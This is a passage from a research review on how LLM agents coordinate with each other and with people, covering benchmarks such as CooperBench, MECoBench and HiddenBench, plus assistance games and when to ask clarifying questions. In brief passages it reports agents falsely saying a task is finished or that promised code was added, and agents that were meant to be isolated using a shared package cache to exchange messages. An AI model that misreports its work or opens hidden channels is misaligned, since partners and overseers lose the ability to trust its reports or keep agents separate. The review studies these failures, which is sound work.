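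Teams also had trouble using extra members. With 20 agents instead of 10, the best possible output rose from 204 tasks to 400, but Sonnet 4's output rose only from 132 to 204.

### Do stronger models share more?

Yadav and colleagues found that capability didn't predict cooperation, while Anthropic found that stronger models pooled facts better. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Yadav and colleagues' correlation of 0.16 between capability and output comes from only eight models. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with a strong relationship in either direction.

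The two experiments also require different skills. In the free-sharing game, agents know who holds each piece of information and ask for it by name. Answering takes almost no thought, so a stronger model has little advantage. Better reasoning should help in a hidden-profile group, where an agent has to work out that its own fact is decisive and then persuade three colleagues who agree with each other.

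The payoffs differ too. Anthropic's groups made one joint decision, while in the game a board shows how much each agent has earned. The board may have led o3 to treat the game as a competition and bargain.

Differences in how developers train their models could also matter. Anthropic compared only Claude models. Yadav and colleagues tested models from four companies. The best two came from Google and Anthropic, while three of OpenAI's four models were among the five worst. Li and colleagues saw a similar split on HiddenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro groups reached 67% and the GPT-5 models did little better than the smaller, older GPT-4.1-mini. Running the same models through both experiments would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks and how much from the models.

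### Agents that choose whether to use a message board

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, November 2026) examines what agents do when nobody asks them to share information. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing a few inputs. The prompt mentioned a message board but not the other agents, and it told each agent to maximize its own average score. In the main comparison, all five agents unknowingly had the same eight functions, and each could test eight inputs per function. Pooling their results would have given them up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

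Stronger models tended to post more messages, most clearly among OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Luna posted none, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7 per run, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and GPT-6 Astra 35. But Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also posted none, so capability wasn't the only influence.

Posting didn't always help. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0.5, access to the board raised Sol's score by 0.113 and Astra's by 0.104. Google's Argon 4 posted about as often as Sol but improved by 0.314, from 0.629 to 0.943. Timing probably explains the difference. In the runs that Eichhorn and colleagues illustrate, the Astra agents first shared their results after using seven of their eight tests. An Argon agent asked the others early to "please HOLD your queries", and they waited for its first results before dividing up the remaining tests. Most agents running on Claude Fable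 5.1 checked an empty board, worked alone and posted a summary at the end. When they had 16 or 32 tests per function, no other agent read these summaries.

Sharing helped most when agents had 8 or 16 tests. With 32, they hardly needed each other. With four, Sol and Astra gained little, although pooling should have been especially valuable. In the inspected runs, the agents mostly asked for general advice and rarely requested specific data or noticed that they had the same functions.

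This was one kind of task, with groups made up of copies of a single model, so it doesn't show how agents from different developers would treat each other's messages.

### Agents that share a store without knowing it

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) went further by not telling the agents that they shared a store. Each of four agents had a short arithmetic task and could save values in the store under a name. The prompt described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, and another that the digits of 659838 add up to 39. Both had to submit the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's six-digit number.

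When pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both agents submitted the right product in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description, got 47 of 50. No pair succeeded in either version when each agent had a private store, so each agent had been getting the half of the information it lacked from the other.

The result depended on one instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". With it, an agent read another's entry in all 50 runs, compared with only 1 of 50 without it. The agents all looked at the store in their first step, when it was still empty. Nearly all of those given the instruction looked again after their partner had written something, but none of the others did.

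Other models failed because they rarely or never saved their results. The paired Claude Sonnet 5 agents saved a result in only 9 of 50 runs, and the Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never did in 100. When the researchers put the partner's result in the store beforehand, both models used it and succeeded in at least 48 of 50 runs. In the main study, an agent's list of saved names included another agent's entry in 501 runs, and in 493 of those an agent then read another agent's entry.

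Agents can also overwrite each other's work in a shared store. In the same example run, the other two agents both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second answer replaced the first. The first agent later found 77 where it had saved 52. It recognized the mistake and submitted 52, but an agent with a harder problem might not have noticed. Labeling every entry with its author and giving each agent its own set of names would prevent this.

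A builder who wants agents to work independently, for example before a vote, has to give them separate storage. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared cache of software packages to exchange messages.

### Which kinds of message help

In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the content of messages. Agents in a simulated home had to find objects and put them in the right places. In parallel tasks they could go anywhere, but in sequential tasks each agent had to stay in its own rooms, so they had to hand objects over. Without messages, success fell, and it fell much further in the sequential tasks.

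The researchers sorted the messages by keywords and compared the success rates of runs with and without each type. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Type of message | Parallel tasks | Sequential tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a partner for a specific action, such as picking up an object | +12.2 | +13.1 |
| States the sender's own plan | +4.6 | +16.9 |
| Gives the sender's location | +9.1 | +7.6 |
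| Reports finding an object | +5.0 | −6.7 |
| Assigns a room or a subtask | +1.9 | −11.5 |
| Corrects a mistake | −6.7 | −11.3 |
| Asks where a partner is or what it is doing | −10.1 | −15.5 |

These differences don't show what caused what. Agents probably ask where a partner is, or correct a mistake, when a run is already going badly, so this evidence doesn't justify discouraging questions. Comparing requests for a specific action with assignments of a whole room is more useful, since both give a partner work. Even then, the difference may arise because stronger models write more specific requests.

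When researchers replaced messages between agents with a shared memory, the agents used far fewer tokens and did better on parallel tasks but worse on sequential ones. Shared memory may therefore be enough when agents can work separately, but an agent handing work to another may need to send a message at the right moment.

In 1% to 1.5% of runs, an agent wrongly told the others that the task was finished, and the team could stop early. These false reports reduced success by 73.7% in parallel tasks and 40.9% in sequential ones. Coding agents have a related problem when they promise a change and don't make it.

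### A template for messages and briefs

A useful message has four parts:

- **The fact and its source.** The recipient can check a fact that comes with a source, which offers some protection against the kind of false report in Anthropic's scout experiment.
- **What it changes.** In HiddenBench, groups did much better when agents shared facts that mattered for the decision and gave a reason to doubt the favorite.
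- **A request to a named agent for a specific action.** This was the type of message most consistently linked to success in MECoBench.
- **A deadline that comes before the next commitment.** Argon's agents gained by planning their tests together before using them up.

In the warehouse example, Agent A could write: "Dock Street flooded last March (insurance file, page 4). That counts against our current favorite, and I may be the only one with this file. Agent B, please check whether the lease covers flood damage and post the clause before we vote."

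A message that reports finished work should include evidence, such as a test result or the file's location, so that a partner can check the work before stopping.

A brief to a subagent needs more, because the subagent starts with nothing but the brief. Besides the details that Anthropic had the lead agent specify in its research system, such as an objective and an output format, the experiments above suggest including:

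- **The decision that the result will feed into, and the current favorite.** The subagent can then recognize evidence against it.
- **What the lead already knows.** The subagent can then put new facts first.
- **Who has what, and how to exchange it.** The three-step procedure from the free-sharing game (ask, send, submit) fits here.
- **Where to save results, and under what name.** Intermediate results belong there too, since some models don't save them unprompted.
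- **When to stop.** The brief should list what the subagent must have received before it answers, and tell it to check the store again first.

For the warehouse, a lead could write: "We are choosing between Dock Street and Mill Road, and Dock Street is ahead on rent, location and loading bays. Read the insurance files for both and report anything that would change the choice, with page numbers, in at most 200 words. Agent B has the permits and Agent C has the landlords' letters, so ask them for what you need and answer their requests first. Save your findings as 'insurance-A'. Before you finish, check the shared folder again, and don't recommend a warehouse until B's and C's entries are there."

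## Keeping separate actions compatible

Agents that have told each other everything relevant can still take incompatible actions. They may choose at the same moment, before either can see the other's choice. One may act on an outdated idea of what its partner is doing, or rely on a promise it can't check.

### Choosing at the same moment

Computer scientists illustrate simultaneous choice with the dining philosophers, a problem that Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each waits for a neighbor to put one down and nobody eats, which is called a deadlock. Talking may not help, because if all five announce that they'll put their forks down and try again, they can end up in the same position.

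*DPBench* (2026) uses this problem to test agents, keeping the model the same and changing the rules for how they interact. It includes two classical fixes, each enough to prevent deadlock. With resource ordering, the forks are numbered and everyone picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A philosopher stuck holding one fork must then be waiting for a higher-numbered one, whose holder is either eating or waiting for a fork numbered higher still. The numbers can't rise forever, so somebody can always eat. With symmetry breaking, the philosophers don't all follow the same rule. If one reaches right first while the others reach left, they can't all end up waiting in a circle. Symmetry is a particular risk for agents, since copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to reason alike.

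In household chores, the contested object may be a knife. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, tested 11 models on 897 simulated tasks, some of which require several agents to prepare food with one knife. When the agents decide separately, they all choose from the same snapshot of the room, and the simulator then carries out their choices in a fixed order. Two agents that reach for the knife together therefore collide. The score for sharing a tool is

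(1 − c/a) × min(1, M*/L),

where *c* is the number of collisions in *a* attempts to use the tool, *L* is the number of steps the team took, and *M\** is the number in a reference plan. A team that collides in 2 of 10 attempts and takes 25 steps instead of 20 scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Teams did better with a single planner that received everyone's observations than with separate agents. Letting the separate agents talk narrowed the gap but did not close it. In GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, scores on four kinds of coordination (sharing tools, dividing chores, keeping steps in order and handing objects over) were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16.

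### Two programmers, one codebase

In software, two agents can both finish their work before anyone notices that the results clash. CooperBench is designed to produce such clashes by having two agents each add a feature to the same code. Khatua and colleagues wrote 199 features for 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The features change 52 lines on average, and the researchers paired those likely to affect the same code. In 77.3% of the pairs, the researchers' own two solutions conflict when merged.

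Once both agents have stopped, a program combines their changes. It first tries an ordinary merge in Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code. Git reports a conflict when both agents have changed the same lines. If this merge doesn't produce working code, the program keeps the lines from both sides, and as a last resort a small trained model cleans up what is left. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

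These are the success rates over the 652 tasks, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The two strongest models do slightly better here than the 25% given in the paper's summary. The GPT-5 pairs kept 58% of the single agent's successes, and the Claude pairs kept 55%.

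The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination, while harder ones don't. In a small test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### Where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks with messages switched off, and the success rate hardly changed. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks either way, and Claude pairs on 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

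Messages did reduce merge conflicts, however. With Git's ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. Messages made no difference to the final success rate partly because the scoring program then applied more forgiving merge steps, which repaired many of the conflicts between agents that had not exchanged messages. A team that relies on ordinary merges would probably benefit from messages.

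The timing of a plan seemed to matter. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% of the others. This is a correlation, and agents that plan early may be better coordinated in other ways. But the pattern held at seven of eight difficulty levels, so it doesn't arise just because easy tasks allow more planning. Agents also mentioned specific line numbers more often in runs without conflicts, 32.6 times on average compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts.

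An agent can know which lines its partner will edit without knowing what the new code will do. In one task, two agents had to extend `groupby`, a function in the Jinja library that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same list at the top of the function, so the agents exchanged 10 messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly set the case option to off by default. The second added both options to avoid a conflict and reported that the case option was on. Neither noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

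Newer models have the same problem. A report on GPT-5.5 from the benchmark's own project (CooperBench, 2026) found that 22 of 50 pairs of agents in one test failed even though their changes merged without a conflict. In some cases, both agents had written the same helper function in different ways.

### Why agents that have talked still collide

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned a main cause to each.

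They attributed 42% to expectation, meaning that an agent clearly said what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In one run, an agent was adding a format for GUIDs, a type of identifier, and warned its partner in capital letters that adding the same format would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the GUID format. The merged code kept the partner's version, which was wrong, and the tests failed.

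Another 32% were failures of commitment, in which an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner was working in a separate copy, so it couldn't verify the report.

The remaining 26% were communication failures. For example, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer, so both continued with assumptions that might not match. With only 50 runs, each percentage is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so expectation may not be the most common cause.

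One explanation for these failures is that the models lack social skills. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the researchers say that developers will have to train agents to collaborate and that better prompts won't be enough. Khatua and colleagues also suspect that models have learned to distrust claims they can't verify. This makes sense with users who may be trying to mislead them, but it causes trouble with a partner whose work they can't see.

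The other explanation is that the arrangement gives the agents nothing to check. If so, the same model should do much better when it can see its partner's code.

### Results with newer models

Tests with GPT-5.5 support the second explanation, at least in part. On 50 of the pairs, agents that could exchange messages but not code succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 51% for one agent doing both features. The newer model therefore still lost about half its success rate in the original arrangement. When the two agents could also share code through Git, they reached 56%, roughly equal to the single agent given the project's estimate of about seven points of noise. With a different program for running the agents, sharing pairs did worse than a single agent, at 42% compared with 56%.

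A larger test by CooperBench (2026) covered the whole benchmark:

| Arrangement, GPT-5.5 | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two peers sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Sharing code created a new way to fail. In 32% of the peer pairs, both agents submitted identical changes because each had copied the other's work, and the pair often ended up with only one of the two features.

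The lead avoided this by putting together a single version, typically working for more than two minutes after the other agent had finished, about half of the total time. The shared notes also seemed important. When the researchers removed them on a sample of 50 tasks, success fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. Removing the formal procedure for sending requests and replies did no harm.

Two Claude Opus 4.6 agents also did worse than one. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 47 pairs of features to a single agent and to two agents. The single agent succeeded on 26 pairs and the two agents on 13.

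Du and colleagues also examined the benchmark and concluded that 183 of the 652 pairs were unfair because their hidden tests depended on something that the assignment left out or contradicted. One assignment, for example, called an option "compress", but the test called it "compression". In 14 pairs, the main problem was a clash between the two features or their tests, even though the benchmark's creators had checked a joint solution for every set.

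With the flawed pairs removed, GPT-5.5's scores rise to 66% for the single agent, 59% for the peers and 74% for the team with a lead. The original percentages were therefore too low as estimates of what agents can do, but the comparison between one agent and two is still valid because the order is the same.

### Two halves of a maze

A coding task can fail because the programming is hard. To separate that from the difficulty of cooperating, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, used mazes on a grid of six by six squares. Two agents each get a copy of the same maze with about half of the squares hidden, and the copies together show everything. The agents must agree on each move before making it, and they can describe the maze in any way they like. The score is

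(a − b)/a,

where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is how far the pair still is from the goal when it stops. A pair that stops three steps short on an eight-step route scores 5/8, or about 0.63.

Most of the 32 models tested could solve at least part of these mazes alone, even when the information came in two half-finished maps. Nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

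Some pairs never established how to name a square. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent wrote positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way, so they didn't reveal the misunderstanding. The agents then disagreed about which squares were walls. OpenAI's o3, a successful model, typically opened by stating its coordinate system, describing its map and asking about particular hidden squares.

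The opening message had a lasting effect. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation, the weaker model opened vaguely, and o3 copied its style and stopped trying to describe the whole map.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before two copies of a weaker model took over. This raised the score substantially, although o3 had seen only its own half of the maze and couldn't have planned the whole route. The later o3 joined the conversation, the less it helped. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but because it was an experiment, it supports the idea that agents should settle the basics in their first message more strongly than CooperBench's correlation does.

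### Conventions and strangers

The order of coordinates is a convention, a way of acting that works because every partner expects it. Row first and column first work equally well, as long as both agents use the same order.

An agent that practices only with copies of itself can learn a convention that nobody else uses. Suppose two cooks have to walk around a counter, and they earn one point if they go in the same direction. If they go in opposite directions, they block each other and earn nothing. An agent that has learned to go clockwise always scores 1 with its own copy. If half of all training runs settle on each direction, two agents from different runs match half the time and average 0.5. With *k* equally good conventions, the average is 1/*k*. Researchers call practice with a copy self-play, and a test with a separately trained partner cross-play. Working with a partner one has never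 met is called zero-shot coordination.

Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a score for the soups they deliver, is a popular test of coordination. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that when agents from separate training runs held an onion just below a pot, some preferred to move left and others to head for the pot. The researchers trained a new agent with many such partners in many randomly generated kitchens. They also trained it to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. In games with 73 people, it earned higher scores than five other agents, and players rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

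Until recently, chatbots were poor at keeping their actions compatible with a partner's. Earlier in 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by models of the GPT-5.2 generation coordinated badly with unseen partners, even in simple tasks. In November, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models did much better.

Researchers gave a coding agent the rules of a game and told it to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The agent could run the game and revise its program, but it could test the program only against itself. It had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the programs from other runs. Each model did this six times from scratch, and the researchers then paired the programs from different runs.

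The table shows cross-play scores on six kitchen layouts from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which scores can fall below zero. The second column gives the best of the four earlier training methods in the comparison.

| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
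| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 6 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 6 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

All four models beat the best earlier method on every layout. The test-time layouts require partners to form a convention during the game, which earlier methods couldn't do. The programs did this in ways such as taking complementary roles and modeling how the partner would respond. In a version of the cooperative card game Yokai where players had to remember the cards, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 with partners from other runs, compared with 5.7 for a small group of human pairs.

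The models may have succeeded partly because they already knew the games, although GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six Overcooked layouts, and the good results extended to newly designed ones. The improvement over the earlier study could come from stronger models, from the chance to test programs, or both, since Hayler and colleagues' models wrote each program in one go and couldn't test it. Within the new study, where every model could test its work, stronger models tended to write programs that coordinated better.

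Cross-play between runs of one model is also easier than coordinating with a real stranger, because similar reasoning leads to similar choices. Chirra and colleagues call cross-play a necessary but insufficient condition, but also report that programs written by models from different families were compatible.

Partners can sometimes agree on conventions without practicing together. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Experienced groups agree on what a hint implies beyond its literal meaning, for instance that a hint about one card means "play it now". Chirra and colleagues gave their coding agents a written description of the conventions that one community of human players uses. The resulting programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did.

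The programs were weaker than the best earlier agents when playing with copies of themselves. The researchers therefore trained another agent by self-play while steering it toward the moves a coding agent's program would choose. This hybrid roughly matched the best earlier agents in self-play. It also scored highest both with the convention-following bot and with bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people.

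These games have fixed rules that both partners know. A pair in CooperBench has a harder problem, since each agent sees only its own assignment. An agent may guess correctly how a sensible partner would behave and still not know which default setting the partner's feature requires. Conventions can reduce how much agents have to say, but agents still have to tell each other specific facts like this.

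### Taking turns

The simplest way to prevent simultaneous choices is to let one agent finish before the other starts. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 agents, with the second agent starting from the first one's finished code. In seven of 28 pairs of features, agents working in parallel broke a feature that a single agent had built successfully, while agents working in sequence never did.

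Taking turns didn't always make a team better than one agent. On the 14 pairs with the most closely connected code, agents taking turns and a single agent each succeeded on five, while agents working in parallel succeeded on two. Taking turns also loses the time a team might have saved by working in parallel. It therefore makes most sense for the parts of a job that affect each other, or when one agent would run out of room.

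### Ownership

Ownership means that only one agent may change a given file, tool or other resource at a time. In successful CooperBench runs, agents sometimes divided the code into exact ranges of lines, and both confirmed the split. This works as long as the agents know in advance what they'll need to change.

Agents working separately often make incompatible changes. In CooperAgents, a planning agent divided each job into independent pieces before any coding began. When the planner divided the work by file, it had to give everything to one agent, because the paired features always shared files. When it divided the work by regions within a file, 12 of 14 merges still had conflicts. No one can know for certain which lines a feature will touch until someone has written it.

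*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a more flexible system in which coding agents declare what they intend to change, software enforces these claims, and the claims can change as the work proceeds. The paper describes the design and leaves its main test, on 30 CooperBench pairs, for later.

Ownership also doesn't ensure that the owner is well informed, so putting one agent in charge of checkout didn't fix the group food orders.

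### Checkable commitments

When an agent reports that it has finished something, its partner needs a way to check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact first line of a function, with its options and defaults, or agree on exactly where to insert code. In the `groupby` task, the agents could have caught the wrong default by comparing the line of code itself.

Software can also enforce a commitment. Relic lets a team of coding agents propose rules after something goes wrong, then builds the approved rules into the program that runs the agents. One rule stops an agent from merging a change to a shared interface until a reviewer has checked the change against the written specification and current test results.

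Du and colleagues tested whether enforcement matters by giving rules from earlier teams to new agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents without the rules passed 25.4% of the tests, agents given the rules as text passed 34.6%, and agents with the same rules enforced passed 41.2%. Enforcing the rules instead of only stating them added 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6, so the gain could be very small. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, enforcement also did better, by 7.2 points.

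On the 47 CooperBench pairs, Relic raised two Opus 4.6 agents from 13 successes to 28. A single agent had 26, so Relic closed the gap but didn't clearly beat it. On the wider benchmark, Relic scored 79%, compared with 74% for a GPT-5.5 team with a lead agent. But that comparison is between different models, and it depends on exclusions made by Relic's own developers. Without those exclusions, both systems scored about 63%.

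### Integration tests

Git's merge can detect when two agents edited the same lines, but someone has to run the combined program to find out whether they made incompatible assumptions about what the code should do.

In CooperAgents, the most common team failure on closely connected features was that the second agent broke the first agent's feature while adding its own. CooperAgents therefore had the first agent write a small test that the second agent had to keep passing. On the 14 closely connected pairs, successes rose from five to eight, and in all three new successes the second agent no longer broke the first agent's feature. On two other sets, where this failure was rare or absent, successes fell by one each. These are single runs on 10 to 14 pairs, and even three improvements with no losses on the closely connected pairs could easily be luck.

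The test helped much less when agents worked in parallel, raising successes from two to three. An agent can't run its partner's test against code its partner hasn't finished, so the clash appears only at the end, when it's harder to repair.

The researchers also tried a method in which two agents start in parallel and a program tries to merge their changes. If the merge is clean, the team keeps the result. If not, it goes back and works in sequence. On simple tasks with separate parts, this took 4.1 seconds, compared with 8.0 in sequence. On 20 CooperBench runs, every merge failed, so the team worked in sequence each time. A builder who copies this method should also run both agents' tests after the merge, since cleanly merged code can still contain two different defaults for the same option.

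## Working with a person: when to ask, act or hand over

When a chatbot works with a person, success depends on what the person wants. The person knows the goal, at least roughly, but the chatbot has to learn it while doing the work. It often can't look up the answer, as two coding agents can when they disagree about a default setting and check the code. At each step, the chatbot can ask, act on its best guess, or leave the step to the person.

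### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this situation as a game between a human and a robot, which later work calls an assistance game. The two act in the same world, see each other's actions, and at every step receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is. Sharing the reward doesn't mean sharing the human's tastes. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, not to want coffee.

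The robot gets more reward when it serves the human's real goal, so it gains from anything that helps it work out that goal, and nobody has to add a rule telling it to ask. By the same logic, a robot that is certain has no reason to ask, even if it is wrong about the goal.

The human also has a reason to teach, which can mean acting differently than they would alone. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no information about their preferences would then infer that they clearly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The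 human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The assistance game is a special case of the Dec-POMDP, but it is exponentially easier to solve, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. The assistant's current beliefs about θ contain everything it needs from the past. Even so, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly kept to small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interactions in which both players learn. Its algorithms learn faster if the players first agree on a code that links the human's actions to the assistant's strategies.

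The model also assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Real users often find out what they want by seeing a first attempt, so a chatbot may need to show them something before it can ask a useful question.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a chatbot is 70% sure that a person wants option A and not option B. The right choice is worth 10 points, the wrong one costs 5, and a question costs 1 in time and attention. Acting now is worth

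0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

If the answer settles the matter, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the chatbot should ask.

At confidence *p*, acting is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5. This reaches 9 when p = 14/15, or about 93%, and above that the chatbot should stop asking and act. In general, asking pays when

(1 − p) × D > c,

where *D* is the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one, and *c* is the cost of the question. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what a mistake costs:

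| If the chatbot chooses wrongly | D | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| The person loses 5 points | 15 | 93% |
| The person loses 90 points, for example on a ticket they can't return | 100 | 99% |
| The person corrects it with 2 points of effort and still gets the full 10 | 2 | 50% |

In the last case, a chatbot that is 70% sure should act, because acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea in one of its prompts, which tells the assistant that the user will correct an off-topic answer, so it can commit to an answer sooner.

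A single confidence threshold can't suit all three cases. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the burden on the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without any tuning. Its advantage reached 1.36 points of utility when questions placed a high burden on the user.

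The calculation can go wrong if the chatbot misjudges how likely it is to be right or how much it will learn by asking. If it is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time, it will act, expecting 9.25 points but getting 5.5 on average. If a vague question settles the matter only half the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.5 − 1 = 6.75 points, which is well below the 9 points for a question that always settles it but still better than the 5.5 for guessing.

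Sometimes the chatbot knows what the person wants but may not be able to do it. Asking about preferences won't help then, but handing the step over to the person might. If the step takes the person 4 points of effort, handing over is worth 6 points. With the same payoffs as before, handing over is better than trying whenever the chatbot's chance of success is below about 73%.

### Goals that arrive in pieces

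Asking helps only if the chatbot uses the answers. *SeDT* (2026) describes a test of this in which researchers split a complete instruction into separate facts and reveal one per turn. The total information stays the same, so any drop in performance comes from receiving it gradually. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that the original study found a drop of about 30% across all the models it tested.

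*Intent Mismatch* attributes the lost performance to a gap between what a particular user means and what a model trained for the average user assumes, whereas the original study attributed it to unreliable models. The paper proposes rewriting the user's input before the model answers, which recovered much of the lost performance in a range of models.

Training can also help. Chen, Wu and Leskovec reported in *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) that even frontier models still did worse when a request was revealed gradually than when it was given all at once. They trained smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to answer a gradually revealed request the way the same model answers the complete one. On gradually revealed requests, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete ones.

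Some newer models are good at a related skill, getting a missing fact out of a partner. In November, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams of agents where one teammate followed a script. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts. In one set of tasks, the scripted teammate played a partner who had the deciding fact but didn't realise it mattered. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, compared with 30% for the models with downloadable weights. The tests don't split up an instruction, so they can't show whether the 30% drop caused by splitting one up has disappeared.

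### Sharing control of the work

Most chatbots take strict turns with the user. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets a person and an agent work on the same document or data at the same time. Either can edit the work, send several messages in a row, or wait. The system notifies the agent when the shared work changes, a message arrives, or nothing has happened for a while.

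In the main study, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They planned trips, analyzed data, or wrote the section of a research paper that reviews related work. They then compared the result with what an agent working alone had produced from the same request.

| Task (50 sessions each) | Users preferred the joint result | Satisfaction with the collaboration, out of 5 |
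|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 |
| Related-work section | 66% | 3.06 |

Some users may have favored work they helped produce. The comparison also leaves out what they could have done without an agent, which needs a separate test.

Users were least satisfied on the task where they tended to have the most expertise. They often had firm ideas about how to organize the papers and ended up giving step-by-step instructions. They also made more of the edits themselves on this task. Across the three tasks, 21% to 32% of what users did was direct work on the shared material, and the rest was communication and waiting.

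Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions, such as the agent working without reporting progress or not saying that it had finished. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered.

They also ran tests with a simulated user and a limit of 30 steps, which collaborating agents often used up. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent working alone finished 99% of its travel plans, while the collaborating agent finished 68%. Adding a stage in which the model first chose between acting, sending a message and doing nothing raised the collaborating agent's rate to 94%, but didn't help the other three models finish more plans. With all four models, the plans finished by agents with this stage scored higher than those finished by agents working alone.

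The researchers had 20 professionals per task try the same agent with and without turns. In both travel planning and data analysis, 70% preferred working without turns. The quality of the work was nearly the same, so the benefit was mostly in how the collaboration felt.

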